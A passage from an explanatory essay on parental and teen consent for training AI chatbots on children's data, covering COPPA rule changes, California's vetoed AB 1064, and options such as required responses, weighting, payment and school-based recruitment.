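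The Federal Trade Commission has since dropped the requirement to charge the card and expects more parents to use the method as a result. PRIVO opposed the change because a charge on a bank statement can protect parents by making the consent visible to them.

PRIVO also warned that parents may ignore a text message asking for consent if they don't recognise the number. A parent who replies STOP may be refusing consent or may just want the messages to end, and the sender can't easily tell which.

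Industry groups also warned that the rule requiring separate consent for sharing data with other companies could cause "consent fatigue", in which parents who face too many requests tick boxes without reading them. The trade group Privacy for America added that the rule would hinder "independent research activity". That seems plausible, because a university that wanted identifiable records of young children's mistakes from a tutoring company could get only those of children whose parents had also agreed to the sharing.

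The Commission kept the requirement but let companies ask for both consents in the same sign-up process, as long as the parent agrees to sharing through a separate action. This reduces the work for parents without hiding the choice.

Companies can avoid most of this friction with teenagers, because COPPA covers only children under 13. OpenAI trains on teenagers' conversations unless they or their parents opt out, which is close to passive consent. Judging by the school studies, this probably gives it a more representative group of teenagers than asking each family first would, but it also leaves the company with a much weaker claim that those families agreed.

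### California's plan to let teenagers decide

California briefly considered letting younger teenagers give their own consent to AI training on their data, as part of AB 1064, the vetoed 2025 bill. Contra Costa News' *Bauer-Kahan Introduces Bill to Regulate AI Use for Children* (2025) reports that the bill originally required a parent's written consent before anyone trained a model on a child's personal information.

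By 23 May 2025, the bill had changed to let children aged 13 to 15 agree to training on their own data, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). Younger children needed a parent's agreement, and in both cases the consent had to be for that specific purpose. California's general privacy law uses the same ages for consent to the sale of a child's data.

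The clause applied only to "covered products". These included companion chatbots that might foreseeably cause harmful attachment, and systems that gave children social scores, but probably not an ordinary maths tutor. The committee's summary lists both a flat ban on knowingly training covered products on children's data and the clause that allowed it with consent, so it is unclear how much a 14-year-old's agreement would have permitted.

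The training rules were dropped before the bill reached the governor. *Governor's Veto* (2025), a legislative analysis, says the state Senate removed several provisions that had "raised opposition concerns" and limited the bill to companion chatbots. Supporters, however, said the bill's author had accepted a narrower version because of the state's budget problems. The final text restricted only which companion chatbots companies could offer to children.

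Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that version because he feared it would amount to a ban on minors' use of chatbots. He didn't mention training data in his veto message, so the veto doesn't show whether he thinks teenagers should be able to consent. SB 1119, which he signed a year later, has no such consent provision.

Letting teenagers consent for themselves would have helped those who couldn't safely ask a parent, and would probably have included a wider range of families. But the clause set no limit on risk and required no outside review, so a company could have asked for consent from a 13-year-old who already thought of its chatbot as a friend.

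### Ways to improve consent

A company could require every parent to answer yes or no, and give the child the same service either way. Koning and van der Rijst mention an earlier study that required parents to respond and had an 85% response rate. The Dutch school instead posted its request on its online platform, where parents could ignore it. With a required answer, parents could still refuse, but a child's participation would no longer depend on whether a parent remembered the form. This seems the most promising change for chatbots, since an app can easily include the question in the setup of a child's account.

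Quotas and weights can correct differences that a company knows about. In the distress example, the company could count each distressed child as 1.7 children and each other child as 0.825, which would restore the true share of 34%. It would first have to learn the true share, perhaps from a separate survey. Weighting also can't correct differences between distressed children whose parents consent and those whose parents don't. If the first group talks openly about their problems and the second only hints at them, weighting will only make the children who talk openly count for more.

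Payment might attract families who would otherwise ignore the request, but it could also persuade poorer parents to accept a risk they would refuse if they had more money. A modest payment for the child's time that doesn't depend on what the child says would be fairer than paying for sensitive conversations. Koning and van der Rijst suggest that making it easier for parents to consent works better than offering them more in return.

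Schools can reach families who would not answer a technology company. *Observational research with adolescents* notes that some school studies achieved high response rates even with active consent, by involving principals, teachers, parents and pupils. This takes time and money, and a pupil may find it hard to refuse a request that comes through a teacher. Under American law, schools may also need parents' written consent before surveying pupils on certain sensitive subjects, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Universal Mental Health Screening in Schools*.

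An ethics board could approve a mixed approach for studies with little risk, in which minors must actively assent and their parents can opt them out. *Safeguarding in adolescent mental health research* describes how a British study of school policies took this approach, partly because the policies were already in place and the researchers didn't expect the study itself to cause harm.

Opinion on this approach is divided. People consulted for *Determining stakeholder priorities and core components for school-based identification*, a study of how schools should identify mental health difficulties, strongly preferred letting parents opt out. Parents were more cautious in *Parents' perceptions of parental consent procedures for social science research* (van Woudenberg, Rozendaal and Buijzen, 2023), which showed 156 of them videos of different kinds of classroom research. They thought active consent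 more appropriate for most kinds, but for secondary school pupils they rated passive consent about as highly for several, including questionnaires and observation.

A study in which teenagers judge chatbot explanations of fractions would fit this approach well. COPPA generally doesn't apply to nonprofits, so a university could include younger children if it ran the model on its own computers and gave the company only the results. Conversations about abuse or self-harm would need stronger protection. A company that wanted to train on young children's everyday conversations would still have to get each parent's active consent, and under S. 4199 it couldn't rely on consent for this at all.
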